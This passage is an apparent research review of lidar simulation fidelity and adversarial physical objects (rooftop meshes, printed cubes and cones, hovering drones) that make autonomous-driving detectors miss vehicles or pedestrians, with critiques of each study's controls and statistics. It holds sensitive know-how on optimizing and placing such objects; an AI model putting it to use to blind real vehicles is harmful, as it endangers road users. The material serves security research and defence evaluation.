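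Zhou and Garau Chen compared simulated and real intensities directly, using real drives on the track that their CARLA scene copies. For each simulated point, they looked up the material's infrared reflectivity at the ray's angle of incidence, with separate values for dry and wet surfaces. They did not model the loss of power with the square of distance because the Ouster sensor already corrects for it. They used one dry and one wet drive to derive the curve that converts the result to Ouster's reflectivity scale, and a second drive in each condition for testing.

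The main error measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the simulated intensity values would have to change to have the same distribution as the real ones. On the first dry drive it was 0.70 for the simulator's original intensities, 0.12 for the new physical model and 0.016 after conversion with the curve. On the test drives it was 0.011 when dry and 0.017 when wet. The dry error is small compared with the real values, which reach about 0.2 in a typical scan. On a wet track most real values are below 0.05, so an error of 0.017 is about a third of that range.

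A stricter measure, which compares the two histograms bin by bin on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), gave 0.38 for the dry test drive and 0.57 for the wet one. Zhou and Garau Chen attribute these high values to sharp spikes in the histograms, where even a small offset counts as a complete mismatch. Part of the remaining error arises because the real track is a patchwork of gravel, soil and, after rain, puddles, whereas the simulated copy has the same material everywhere.

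The thesis also limits its comparison to stretches without vehicles, buildings or dense trees, so its error figures apply to the ground and low plants, not to cars. Each simulated vehicle has a single material label, so its glass, paint and tyres would all reflect alike. The thesis does not test a detector.

The benefit of accurate intensity depends on the detector. When Guillard and colleagues withheld intensity from the network trained on real Waymo scans, its score fell only from 84.8% to 83.4%. The score of the network trained on their corrected CARLA scans fell further, from 59.4% to 55.9%.

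### Scenes reconstructed from recordings

Newer simulators use a recorded drive to build the scene and learn the sensor's behaviour. *URL-Sim* (Qian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) represents a street as about three million small, soft-edged patches. Each patch has a position, a size, an opacity, an intensity and a probability of ray drop, and the last three help determine the return from each virtual pulse. The software adjusts all these values until its virtual scans match the recorded ones. The patches for pedestrians and cyclists move with their bodies, whereas earlier methods of this kind mostly handled rigid vehicles.

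On Waymo scenes, the median distance error was 0.018, presumably in metres, compared with 0.022 for the best of the six other methods. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors much more weight, was 5.98. Most points are accurate to a couple of centimetres, but a few are wrong by many metres. Errors of 30 m in 4% of the directions would be enough to produce the root-mean-square error. They could arise where a simulated ray passes on the wrong side of an edge, or where a ray is dropped in only one of the two scans.

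The test was also fairly easy. Qian and colleagues held back every tenth scan and trained on the others, so the simulator had data from a tenth of a second before and after most test scans. They warn that large viewpoint changes may distort parts of the scene the recording did not cover. They did not run a detector on the results.

These methods are difficult to use in attack research mainly because they learn a surface's behaviour from recorded scans of that surface. *NIDAR* (2026) notes that many of them need real intensity measurements for training or for each new scene. A newly designed shape has no such recordings until someone builds and scans it. Researchers can insert the shape into a reconstructed street, but they need another source for its ray drop and intensity.

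A simulated scan can score high for realism even when most of its points did not come from the simulator. In the 2026 UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge, entrants received CARLA copies of two real junctions, trained detectors on synthetic scans only and ran them on real ones. They also submitted simulated scans, which the organizers scored for realism against real scans of the same junction. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (Chen and Kuo, 2026) describes the winning entry for a junction in Hannover. The unedited copy scored 0.589. Chen and Kuo raised this to 0.947 by dividing the junction into cells a metre wide and giving each cell the number of points it has in reality. That is practically the same as the 0.949 that one set of real scans scored against another. Only about 29% of the points in the submitted scans came from the simulator, and the rest were at random positions within their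 cells.

A detector would be unlikely to find cars in such a scan, and Chen and Kuo trained theirs on other data. Its mean average precision (AP) on real scans was about 0.20, as inferred from the contest's scoring formula. Cars in the simulated copy measured 3.4 by 1.4 m and had about half as many points as real cars, which measured 4.0 by 1.8 m. Rebuilding objects at their real size and density raised the AP for cars from about 0.56 to 0.63 in validation.

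At the other junction, in Los Angeles, *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (Upganlawar, 2026) scored 0.925 for realism and 0.438 for detection. *Multi-source Collaborative Training and Class-aware Fusion for Sim2Real Roadside LiDAR 3D Detection* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did worse on realism (0.887) but better on detection (0.452). About 31% of the points in the real reference scans from this junction were placeholders for pulses without a return, all with the coordinates (0, 0, 0). One of the realism measures stayed poor until Upganlawar added such placeholders to the simulated scans.

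### Average agreement and optimized shapes

Average scores can mislead even without an attack, because a detector that misses one car in the real scan and a different car in the simulated scan gets the same score for both. In Manivasagam and colleagues' tests, simulating ray drop alone brought the average precision (AP) on simulated scans closer to the AP on real ones, but the individual detections agreed less. Adding secondary returns and the other missing points widened the AP gap but made the individual detections agree more. Point counts are an even less direct measure of what the detector reports. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* compares point counts by distance, but its method is expressly not meant to predict how a driving system will perform.

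An adversarial shape makes this problem worse because it is chosen from many candidates for having the lowest detection score in simulation, not sampled at random. Some shapes score low because they are hard to detect in real scans and others because the simulator models them inaccurately, and the simulated score does not distinguish the two cases.

Suppose a detector gives a typical car a confidence of 0.8 and reports anything above 0.5. An attacker tries 1,000 shapes that change the real score by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The simulator adds an independent error that averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest simulated score will then be around 0.34, so the detector misses the car in simulation. On average, only half of that drop is real, so the score on a real scan would be about 0.57 and the detector would still report the car. If the simulator's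 error still averaged zero but had a standard deviation of 0.03, the best shape would score about 0.46 in simulation and 0.49 in reality, and the attack would narrowly succeed.

None of the comparisons above included an optimized shape, so their application to attacks is an inference. The simulator has little error for an optimized shape to exploit when the object is large, matt and close to the sensor. Researchers can also reduce the exploitation of simulator errors by optimizing a shape over many distances, angles and random disturbances, so that it gains little from an error in any one scan. This does not help with an error that every simulated scan shares, such as a car with the wrong outline or glass that always returns a point.

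If a search in simulation finds no adversarial shape, a real lidar may still be vulnerable to one. A shape might fool a real detector through secondary returns or the false points that a wide beam produces at edges, and the search may miss that shape if the simulator doesn't model these effects.

Manivasagam and colleagues' method could test the inference directly. A real lidar and its virtual copy would each scan an optimized object and an ordinary one of the same size and material. If the real and simulated scans led to the same detections for the ordinary object but different ones for the optimized object, the difference would show how much of the attack's success came from the simulator.

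## Adversarial shapes tested in simulation

A search for an adversarial shape usually starts with a mesh, a closed surface of small triangles, in the shape of a plain object such as a sphere. Software inserts the mesh into a lidar scan, runs a detector on the result, and moves the triangles' corners to lower the detector's confidence, repeating these steps many times. In most of these studies, idealized ray casting produces the inserted object's points, while the rest of the scan is a real recording.

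### From a plain mesh to an adversarial one

The software computes the object's points by casting rays in the directions the lidar would have fired near it. A standard formula, the Möller–Trumbore algorithm, finds where a ray crosses a triangle, and the nearest crossing becomes a point. Some studies make this slightly more realistic. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) takes the ray directions from a real scan, because directions set by hand might miss the fluctuations of a real sensor. *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021) adds a small amount of noise to match the lidar that recorded the data. *Adv3D* (2023) instead rebuilds the whole scene from recorded lidar points and their intensities, then scans the rebuilt scene.

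The search then minimizes a sum of two terms:

total loss = detection loss + λ × roughness

In an early study of objects on car roofs, *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) computed the detection loss from every candidate box that overlaps the target car. Each box contributes its IoU with the true box times −log(1 − s), where s is the detector's confidence. The log term is 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.1 at a confidence of 0.1, so the search works mainly on high-confidence boxes. A roughness penalty, weighted by a constant λ, favours smooth shapes. Roughness is the squared distance between each corner of the mesh and the average position of its neighbours, added up over all corners, so a lone spike makes it large.

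If the software can calculate how a small movement of a mesh corner changes the detector's output, it uses that gradient to adjust the shape. Some detectors include steps that prevent this calculation, such as sorting points into cells marked occupied or empty. For these, Tu's team used a genetic algorithm, which mutates a set of candidate meshes and keeps the best. The two methods hid cars about equally well.

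Smoothness makes a shape easier to manufacture and limits how far the search can exploit the software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, penalize roughness to suppress fine surface detail that works only in the differentiable approximation used during the search. They also warn that larger deformations overfit this approximation. They test the finished shape on the original detector, which reveals errors in the approximated detector but not in the ray casting, because the simulated tests also use ray casting to produce the object's points.

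### Hiding a car under a rooftop object

Tu and colleagues placed their mesh on cars in KITTI, a public set of real German driving scans. They optimized one shape over 6,864 cars, instead of fitting a new shape to each scene, and tested it on 6,544 others. The starting object was a flattened sphere 1.4 m wide and 1 m tall. To find the roof, the software fitted a car model to the recorded points and took the top 20 cm of the model.

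A car counted as hidden if the detector found it with an IoU above 0.7 when the object was absent but not when it was present. The success rate was 77.3% against PIXOR, which represents the scan as a top-down grid of occupied cells, and 80.9% against a version of PIXOR that also uses point density. It was 57.5% against PointPillars, which groups points into vertical columns, and 32.3% against PointRCNN, which works on the points directly. None of the versions tested used intensity, so the missing intensity model did not affect these results.

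With the 0.7 requirement, some of the "hidden" cars may have been detected but given a misplaced box. The researchers also plotted detection at looser requirements, where the optimized shape still caused a large drop and the plain sphere had little effect.

When the software inserts the object's points into the scan, it doesn't delete the recorded points behind them. The lidar therefore appears to measure both the object and a building behind it in the same direction, although a real solid object would block the building. The effect is probably modest for an object on a roof, where much of the background is sky. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by removing the points behind the object.

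Tu's team also tried furniture and sports equipment, with and without optimization, against PIXOR:

| Object on the roof | Success, plain | Success, optimized |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% |

The optimized objects still look like furniture because no corner could move by more than 3 cm, but the search could also turn each object freely and shift it by up to 10 cm. The couch is 1.69 m long and 0.85 m deep, so turning it by 90° doubles or halves the width facing a lidar behind the car. Some of the gain from 23.3% to 68.6% may come from the couch's orientation, and that part would carry over to a real car much better than 3 cm changes in shape, which are close to the 2 cm scatter in Rife and Li's lidar readings of a flat wall.

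The attack seems to depend heavily on how little roof cargo appeared in the detector's training data. After the researchers retrained PIXOR on scans with random shapes on car roofs, a new search against the retrained detector succeeded only 14.4% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary scans did not fall. The researchers conclude that an attacker could 3D-print the mesh, but they do not report building one, and all their success rates come from simulation.

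### Scan lines and surface detail

A lidar records a shape only where its beams land. Near the horizontal, the height between two neighbouring scan lines on an upright surface is roughly:

gap = distance × tan(angular step)

KITTI's lidar, the 64-laser Velodyne HDL-64E, has a vertical step of about 0.4°, so its scan lines are about 10 cm apart at 15 m (15 × 0.0070). The VLP-16 has a step of 2°, so its lines are about 42 cm apart at 12 m (12 × 0.035). The HDL-64E's lines reach that spacing at about 60 m.

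The mesh in the rooftop study has 162 vertices spaced about 19 cm apart over a flattened sphere, so it can't form details finer than that. At 15 m, the HDL-64E puts nine or ten scan lines across an object 1 m tall, and about two of them hit a 19 cm bump. At 12 m, the VLP-16 puts only two or three lines across the same object, and the chance that one hits a 19 cm bump is slightly less than even. The VLP-16 measures every 4 cm along each line at this distance, so it records upright ridges much better than horizontal ones.

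The lines also move when the sensor tilts. A tilt of 0.2°, which a bump in the road could easily cause, shifts every line of the HDL-64E by half the gap between lines, so the lines cross different parts of the object. A shape that works for one set of line positions may fail for another. Tu and colleagues protected against this by optimizing over thousands of cars at different distances, but only for the sensor they simulated. *AE-Morpher* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs adversarial objects to suit a lidar's discrete beams.

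Adding lidar beams can weaken an attack. *OBJVanish* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used carried objects to hide pedestrians from six detectors, and its success rate against all six fell as the number of beams rose from 32 to 128. The largest drop was from 93.0% to 81.6%. A denser scan gives the search for an adversarial shape more surface to work with, but it also gives the detector more evidence of the pedestrian.

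### A plain sphere in KITTI and in CARLA

In July 2025, a research team released an open-source framework for comparing adversarial objects across detectors and datasets. They placed objects on car roofs in scans from KITTI and from KITTI-CARLA, a dataset that imitates KITTI in the CARLA simulator. They attacked five detectors trained on KITTI: PointPillars, PointRCNN, PV-RCNN, Voxel R-CNN and SECOND. They used the unoptimized starting sphere as a control and also reran Tu's method.

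The attack success rates are cuts in the detector's average precision. The bird's-eye version of this score compares only the outlines of boxes seen from above. The 3D version also compares their heights, which is a problem for rooftop objects. If a detector draws an otherwise perfect box around a car 1.5 m tall and includes the 1 m object on top, the IoU is 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.6. At the usual requirement of 0.7 for cars, that counts as a miss, although the detector has found everything that is there. The bird's-eye figures are therefore more informative:

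| Detector | KITTI, plain sphere | KITTI, optimized | CARLA, plain sphere | CARLA, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 10.2% | 26.7% | 33.5% | 46.0% |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5% | 14.0% | 37.9% | 37.6% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2% | 15.0% | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| SECOND | 1.3% | 7.8% | 43.9% | 43.0% |

*Cut in the bird's-eye score. The optimized columns give the better of the framework's two new loss functions.*

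In the KITTI scans, most of the effect came from optimizing the shape, which raised the effect on SECOND from 1.3% to 7.8% and on Voxel R-CNN from 1.2% to 15.0%. In CARLA, optimization added nothing on three of the four detectors. The optimized shape cut SECOND's score by 43% in CARLA, but a plain sphere cut it slightly more. If a paper reported only the optimized shape's result, readers would wrongly credit the shape for the drop.

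The team optimized its shapes on KITTI and then moved them to CARLA, and part of the explanation may be that the fine tuning didn't carry over. That doesn't explain why a plain sphere, which wasn't tuned, did over thirty times as much damage to SECOND in CARLA as in KITTI. The lidar model doesn't explain it either, because ray casting produced the sphere's points in both tests. The two tests differed in the rest of the scan and in how the team scored the results.

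The detectors were trained on real cars, so CARLA's cars, which are scanned without beam divergence or realistic ray drop, are unfamiliar to them. A detector that is barely confident about a car may stop detecting it after any change. This is an inference, but it fits the result of Tu's retraining.

The scoring may matter as much. KITTI-CARLA labels points but supplies no boxes, so the team ran each detector on the unmodified scans and took as ground truth any box that overlapped the labelled car points by more than 70%. This excluded cars that the detector missed but kept those it barely found. If the threshold is 0.5, a small random change has nearly an even chance of turning a car that scores 0.51 into a miss. If a car at 0.49 rises to 0.55, the test counts a false detection because it has no ground-truth box for that car. Random changes can therefore only lower the score, whereas with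 KITTI's human labels, gains and losses can partly cancel out.

The team also set the reflectivity of every point to zero to test geometry alone. This removes CARLA's unrealistic intensities from the comparison, but it gives detectors trained on real reflectivity values inputs unlike their training data, which may make them easier to mislead in both datasets. A real scan of a painted object would contain nonzero reflectivity values.

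A detector that misses cars with something on the roof is dangerous even if nobody optimized the object. But the KITTI scans suggest that the sphere's real effect on SECOND and Voxel R-CNN is close to 1%, so most of the 44% and 29% measured in CARLA is probably an artifact of the test.

Tu's method has produced four different figures against PointRCNN. The original study reported 32.3% on KITTI. In the 2025 framework, the method cut the bird's-eye score by 15.5% on KITTI and 35.8% in CARLA. Li and colleagues reimplemented it in CARLA and reported 79.3%, even though they counted a success only when no box overlapped the target with an IoU of 0.1 or more. The detectors and scenes differed, so these figures do not measure the same quantity. A success rate from a simulator should therefore not be used alone. The difference from a plain object of the same size, in the same place and in the same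 scans, is a much better measure of what the optimization achieved.

### Controls in other simulated attacks

In their CARLA experiments, Li and colleagues first gave virtual pedestrians ordinary objects such as boxes and umbrellas. Across three scenes and six detectors, detection rates fell from 76–96% for pedestrians alone to 10–38% for those with objects. The researchers then used a text-to-3D model to generate people carrying things and optimized the description. Optimized descriptions succeeded 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 71.0% for random ones, so the search added about 17 percentage points. The rest came from carrying anything at all, and the detectors may have had little training on simulated people who carry things. Optimizing only the verb, such as "hold" or "push", gave 62.8%, worse than choosing at random.

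Liu and colleagues wanted objects that one vehicle would miss and others would detect. One of their designs is a hollow structure that lets lidar rays from directly behind pass through. Because the starting shape was already hidden from behind, they turned off the loss term for hiding it and optimized only to keep it visible from the side, so an attack may require little optimization. On simulated scans, PIXOR missed the object from behind 84.7% of the time and PointPillars 60.6%, compared with 20.0% and 9.2% for an ordinary vehicle. The simulation probably overstates how well this design hides, because idealized rays can miss thin edges that a real beam would partly light.

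Success also depends on how the software simulates earlier scans. Cui and colleagues attacked BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras with the current lidar scan and nine previous ones. Their target was a traffic cone with an altered surface and shape. They simulated the cone's lidar points in three ways:

| Cone's points in earlier scans | Detector's score, unaltered cone | Success of the altered cone |
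|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 77.9% |
| Copied from the current scan | 0.39 | 58.6% |
| Recomputed for each sensor position | 0.44 | 82.3% |

The altered cone was identical in all three tests. With no points in the earlier scans, even the unaltered cone scored barely above 0.3, the study's detection threshold, so the alteration only had to lower the score slightly to prevent detection. Recomputing the points is the most realistic option, and here it produced the strongest attack, so better simulation does not always lower an attack's success rate. Cui's team left tests with real sensors to future work.

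### Driving scenarios and one printed object

The 2025 framework also includes four CARLA driving scenarios: another vehicle cuts in, the car follows a leading vehicle, the car follows one while avoiding an obstacle, and the car overtakes a vehicle blocking its way. The team ran PointPillars on each scenario with and without random noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, presumably in metres, ten times the scatter Rife and Li measured on a wall.

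| Average precision, without noise / with noise | Cut-in | Following | Following with obstacle | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No object | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.35 / 0.51 |
| Plain sphere | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.56 / 0.37 | 0.52 / 0.34 | 0.36 / 0.33 |
| Tu's method | 0.55 / 0.33 | 0.51 / 0.30 | 0.52 / 0.34 | 0.34 / 0.32 |
| Framework's optimized shape | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.42 / 0.26 | 0.23 / 0.21 |

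The framework's best evidence that optimization works inside CARLA is that its shape beat the sphere in every scenario, lowering the average score by about 0.16 more without noise and 0.15 more with it. Noise changed the sphere's own effect much more, from a drop of 0.08 to a drop of 0.30, so a plain sphere could do a third of the optimized shape's damage without noise and two thirds with it. Oddly, noise helped PointPillars find cars with no object on them in three of the four scenarios, perhaps because perfectly clean scans look unlike its training data. PointPillars was also the detector the team found most vulnerable, and the scenarios do not show whether the advantage over the sphere extends to SECOND or Voxel R-CNN.

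The team concludes that simulation can serve as an effective proxy for physical feasibility. Its physical evidence is a single demonstration in which a real lidar scanned a 3D-printed object. This supports the claim that a mesh from this kind of search can exist as a solid object and still affect a detector. It doesn't show that success rates in simulation predict success rates on the road, because a shape that works in only one situation out of five would still succeed in a fifth of single demonstrations.

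The framework's software results also weaken the broader reading. A useful proxy should at least rank detectors consistently, but of the five detectors, SECOND was the least affected by optimized shapes in KITTI and the third most affected in CARLA. Voxel R-CNN went from third most affected in KITTI to least affected in CARLA. A printed object could provide stronger evidence than these results if the researchers also scanned a plain sphere of the same size on the same car, at several distances, and the detector still found the car under the sphere.

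## Adversarial shapes built and scanned by real sensors

Several teams have built their adversarial objects and scanned them with real lidar, along with a plain object for comparison. Most of their success rates are close to those from software tests, and a few are higher. But the physical tests are small, typically covering one shape, one lidar model and a few seconds or minutes of driving, and the software success rate reported with them is often for a different object.

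### Printed cubes on a test road

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* reports an early test of this kind. Its method, LiDAR-Adv, reshapes a cube until the detector in Apollo 2.0 misses it. In software, the method hid a 50 cm cube in 32 of 45 combinations of position and angle (71%) and a 75 cm cube in 23 of 45 (51%). For the road test, the researchers printed an object optimized over many positions and angles at once, then drove past it with an HDL-64E lidar on the car. Apollo missed the object in all 36 scans, but detected a plain box of the same size in 12 of 18.

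The 71% software figure comes from a different kind of optimization, so it is not the right one to compare with those 36 misses. In two rounds of software tests, objects like the printed one escaped detection in 41 and 43 of the 45 placements that the search had included, and in 80% to 100% of new placements nearby. The printed object therefore seems to have been no less effective on the road than in software.

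Apollo missed the box in a third of frames even without an attack, so it already had trouble detecting an ordinary object of this size. This somewhat limits the strength of the evidence, because the adversarial shape accounts only for the fall in detection from 67% to zero.

Neighbouring frames are also much alike, so a detector that misses an object in one frame will probably miss it in the next. At ten scans per second, the 36 frames cover less than four seconds and the 18 frames less than two. If Apollo missed the printed object as often as the box, and every frame were an independent trial, the chance of 36 misses in a row would be about 1 in 10¹⁷. The chance rises to 1 in 27 if the whole pass amounts to only three independent trials, and to 1 in 9 if it amounts to two. Each object apparently got only one pass, so we can't tell from the data which of these figures is closest, and ten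 short passes would have been more informative than one long one.

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) report a larger test of this kind for their method, MSF-ADV. They again used an HDL-64E, and drove in front of a printed 75 cm cube and to its left. Apollo 2.5's lidar detector found the printed cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain one in 84 of 99. At the plain cube's rate, it would have found the printed cube about 92 times. Correlation between frames is a much less plausible explanation for this difference than for the one in the smaller test.

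A difference in material is harder to rule out. Apollo's network uses intensity, and the plain cube was apparently an ordinary box rather than a printed one. If the two surfaces reflect infrared light differently, material may explain part of the effect. A plain cube from the same printer would have removed this doubt. The LiDAR-Adv and MSF-ADV papers also share at least six authors, a sensor model and a cube as the starting shape, so they are closer to one line of evidence than to two.

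### Camera and lidar together

MSF-ADV was designed mainly to fool a camera and a lidar at the same time. One shape can do this because it changes both the picture and the point cloud. The researchers inserted altered traffic cones, benches and toy cars into 100 KITTI scenes and counted a success only if the camera detector and the lidar detector both missed the object. The success rate was 91% to 100%, depending on the object and the pair of detectors, although no corner of the mesh had moved more than 2 cm along any axis. Random dents of similar average size in the cone worked only 8% of the time, so the optimization accounted for nearly all of the success in software.

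They also ran Apollo in LGSVL, LG's driving simulator (later SVL). At 30 km/h, the simulated car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the plain cone in all 100. The runs used the same road and cone with small differences in timing and trajectory, so they are closer to one trial repeated many times than to 100 independent trials.

The team never scanned any of these objects at full size with a real lidar. They lost access to their test car after the cube experiment and continued indoors with a printed cone about 15 cm tall, a phone camera and a VLP-16. They multiplied the measured coordinates by 6.67 to simulate a full-sized cone about 3 m away. At 20 random positions, both detectors missed the altered cone 18 times, while at least one detector found a plain printed cone 19 times. When the team swapped in Apollo 2.5's lidar detector, which they had not used in the optimization,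 both detectors missed the altered cone 17 times and at least one found the plain cone 16 times.

Scaling up the points also scales up the sensor's errors. The 2 cm scatter that Rife and Li measured on a wall would become 13 cm at full size. If the 2 cm limit on shape changes was scaled down with the cone, the miniature's largest dents were 3 mm deep, far too small for the lidar to measure reliably. It is therefore unclear why the lidar detector missed the altered cone, and the detector may also have been unreliable on the plain one.

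The published counts are consistent with this. A successful attack requires both detectors to miss, so the plain cone counts as detected if either one finds it. Changing the lidar detector while keeping the camera detector cut the plain cone's detections from 19 to 16. The camera therefore found it at no more than 16 positions, and the newer lidar detector found it at three or more of the others, but the counts don't establish any lidar detections beyond those three. The miniature test is decent evidence that the combined system fails, but it provides little evidence about whether a real lidar can pick up centimetre-sized changes in a cone.

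### How many shapes survive a second simulator

Hiding a car with a rooftop object is harder than hiding a cube, because the detector has to miss the car as well as the object. Zhu and colleagues used Tu's method to make 200 rooftop shapes against each of two detectors, and every shape hid a car at 15 m in software. They then attached the shapes to a virtual car in SVL, scanned it with a virtual 64-line lidar and counted how many shapes still hid the car. They repeated the test with their own method, AE-Morpher, which rebuilds each shape from flat surfaces.

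| Shapes that still hid the car | 10 m | 14 m | 15 m | 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, original shapes | 46.5% | 45.5% | 46.0% | 34.5% |
| PointPillars, rebuilt shapes | 51.5% | 65.0% | 84.0% | 41.0% |
| PointRCNN, original shapes | 38.5% | 55.0% | 58.0% | 44.5% |
| PointRCNN, rebuilt shapes | 41.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 50.5% |

At 15 m, 54% of the original shapes failed against PointPillars and 42% against PointRCNN. Both scans came from software, so a wide beam, a shiny surface or a noisy receiver could not have caused these failures.

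The team's explanation is that the useful information from the search is stored in the corners of the mesh, while most beams land on the faces between them. A beam that lands slightly to one side of a corner can measure quite a different distance on a jagged surface, but nearly the same distance on a flat patch. A small test with a real lidar supports this. Moving the sensor back and forth changed the point cloud a lot for a figurine but hardly at all for a box.

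The rebuilt shapes are still sensitive to distance. Against PointPillars, their survival rate fell from 84% at 15 m to 41% at 16 m. With a vertical step of 0.4°, moving back a metre widens each gap between scan lines by 7 mm. Over nine gaps this adds up to about 6 cm, so some lines shift by more than half a gap.

Another team, Zhu, Miao and colleagues, measured the same fragility in software by moving and deforming Tu's rooftop shape, which they compared with their own attack in *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* The shape hid the car 77% of the time when it was placed exactly right. Shifting it by 15 cm cut the rate to 43%, and distorting it by 5 cm without moving it cut the rate to 54%. Anyone who tapes an object to a car by hand could easily misplace it by several centimetres.

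### Rebuilt shapes on real cars

Zhu and colleagues also tested AE-Morpher on moving cars, first in SVL with Apollo 7.0. The attack success rate was the share of frames in which Apollo missed the target car as the lidar approached to within 2 m. Five rebuilt shapes scored 92% to 100% on approaches from 10 m and 85% to 89% on approaches from 15 m. Their original versions scored 43% to 68% from 10 m and 58% to 70% from 15 m. In one set of simulated drives, the car running Apollo stopped behind a target car with nothing attached, slowed noticeably behind one with an original shape, and crashed into one with a rebuilt shape.

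For the road tests, the team recorded scans with an RS-LiDAR-16, a 16-line sensor, and ran PointPillars on the recordings. At night, with a rebuilt shape on the roof of a Toyota, the detector missed the car in 71.4% of frames as the lidar approached slowly from 12 m. With a plain piece of cardboard in its place, the detector found the car throughout. This control showed that putting just any object on the roof was not enough to hide the car. In daylight, with a shape on the boot of a different car, the detector missed the car in 80.8% of frames between 12 m and 3 m.

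The researchers give no frame counts for either test. A rate of 71.4% could mean 5 of 7 frames or 250 of 350, and 80.8% could mean 21 of 26. Each figure also seems to come from a single approach, so the difference between them probably isn't meaningful. The researchers suggest that the second object's taller layers may have helped, but the car, the mounting position and the time of day also changed.

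They give three reasons why the road results fall short of the simulated ones:

- **Placement.** In software an object can sit anywhere on the car, while a real one has to stay attached. This is convincing, given what a 15 cm shift did to Tu's shape.
- **Scan lines.** The simulated lidar had 64 lines and the real one 16. If the real lines are 2° apart, as on the VLP-16, a car 1.5 m tall gets only three or four of them at 12 m. That could weaken the attack or help it, as fewer lines did in Li's simulations.
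- **Scene complexity.** The researchers compare about 450,000 points in the real environment with about 7,000 in the simulated one, and mention passing cars and people. A detector such as PointPillars relies mostly on points near the car, so distant ones shouldn't matter much. The numbers themselves are also odd. A 16-line sensor with horizontal steps of 0.2° fires 28,800 pulses per turn, so 450,000 points would fill about 16 scans.

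These reasons are not optical, but the virtual and real lidars presumably also differed in beam width, range noise and intensity. The software differed too, with Apollo processing the simulated scans and PointPillars alone processing the road recordings. The simulator recorded a frame every 13 cm, whereas a real lidar records at a steady rate in time and so collects more frames per metre where the car moves slowly.

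The road tests included only rebuilt shapes. An original shape failed a commercial check for 3D printing because its surface intersected itself and wasn't closed. That is a real obstacle for an attacker, but it also means the study has no measurements of how an original shape performs on a real lidar. The claim that rebuilding helps on the road rests on the simulator results and the figurine.

### Ordinary objects in computed positions

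If fine detail is easily lost, an attack that doesn't need it should transfer better. Zhu and colleagues used a search to find a few positions near a car where almost any object would make the detector miss the car. Most of these positions lie around the car's edges, where a few extra points distort the outline the detector has learned. On KITTI scans, the attack hid the car from PIXOR 93% of the time. In a comparison with Tu's shape, the success rate of Zhu's attack fell only from 82% to 78% when the objects were 15 cm out of place, and not at all when the researchers distorted the objects.

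In the physical test, two drones hovered at the computed positions while a car with an Ouster OS1-64 drove towards the target at about 2 m/s. Each drone produced only three to five lidar points, but PIXOR missed the target in 88.5% of 801 frames. At that speed, an approach from 30 m to 5 m takes about 12 seconds, so the 801 frames correspond to only six or seven independent trials, which matches the study's two locations and three directions.

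The attack worked best at long range. PIXOR missed the car in 96% to 100% of frames beyond 20 m, but in only 79% to 83% between 5 m and 10 m, where the car itself returns more points. At 2 m/s, driving the last 5 m takes about 25 frames, and PIXOR would detect the car in four or five of them. Those detections might be enough for a tracker to trigger braking, but the study doesn't include a tracker.

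This test also avoided much of the gap between software and reality. The researchers computed the drones' positions from real lidar scans recorded while approaching the same target, so they simulated only a few added points. For comparison, PIXOR detected the target car before the drones arrived. The physical test did not include drones at random positions, although in software, points in unfavourable places slightly raised the detector's confidence.

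In a later road study, *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used similar objects to test a defence. They trained a network to estimate the surface of a hidden car, delete the points that don't fit it and pass the rest to the detector. They placed pieces of cardboard around a parked car and scanned it with a VLP-32C. In a separate attack, they put an exercise ball on the car as the trigger for a detector trained on poisoned data.

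Against the cardboard attack, the defence restored the car in 26 to 28 of 30 frames (87% to 93%) in each of three locations, close to the 90% to 93% it achieved on KITTI. It did worse with a van as the target, at 80%. The good transfer makes sense because the defence only has to recognize points that lie off the car's surface, and real cardboard produces plenty of them.

The attack's success rate can't be calculated from these figures, because the researchers chose the 30 frames at random from those in which the attack had already worked. They tested optimized shapes only in software, where PIXOR without the defence detected 26% of cars with Tu's object and 16% with AE-Morpher's. The road tests included neither shape, and the 2025 framework's single demonstration with a printed object doesn't fill this gap.

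### A small object beside a bicycle

The strongest controls come from a test of a much smaller object. In *LiDAttack*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) printed a shape that fits in a 20 cm cube and placed it next to a target. They scanned the scene with a Livox Mid-40 lidar and tested three detectors, PointRCNN, PointPillars and PV-RCNN++. Indoors, the detectors got the target wrong 75% to 90% of the time with the printed object, compared with 0% to 15% with a flowerpot or a box. All the published rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials for each.

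In software tests on the team's own recordings of pedestrians and cyclists, attacks that added 40 points to the scan succeeded 75% to 94% of the time. That is about the same as with the printed object, which probably returned at least 40 points at close range. The average success rate was lower, at 44% to 77%, but it includes attacks that added as few as five points. The team had also recorded its data with a Livox lidar, so the sensor changed less between the software and physical tests than it did in the AE-Morpher tests.

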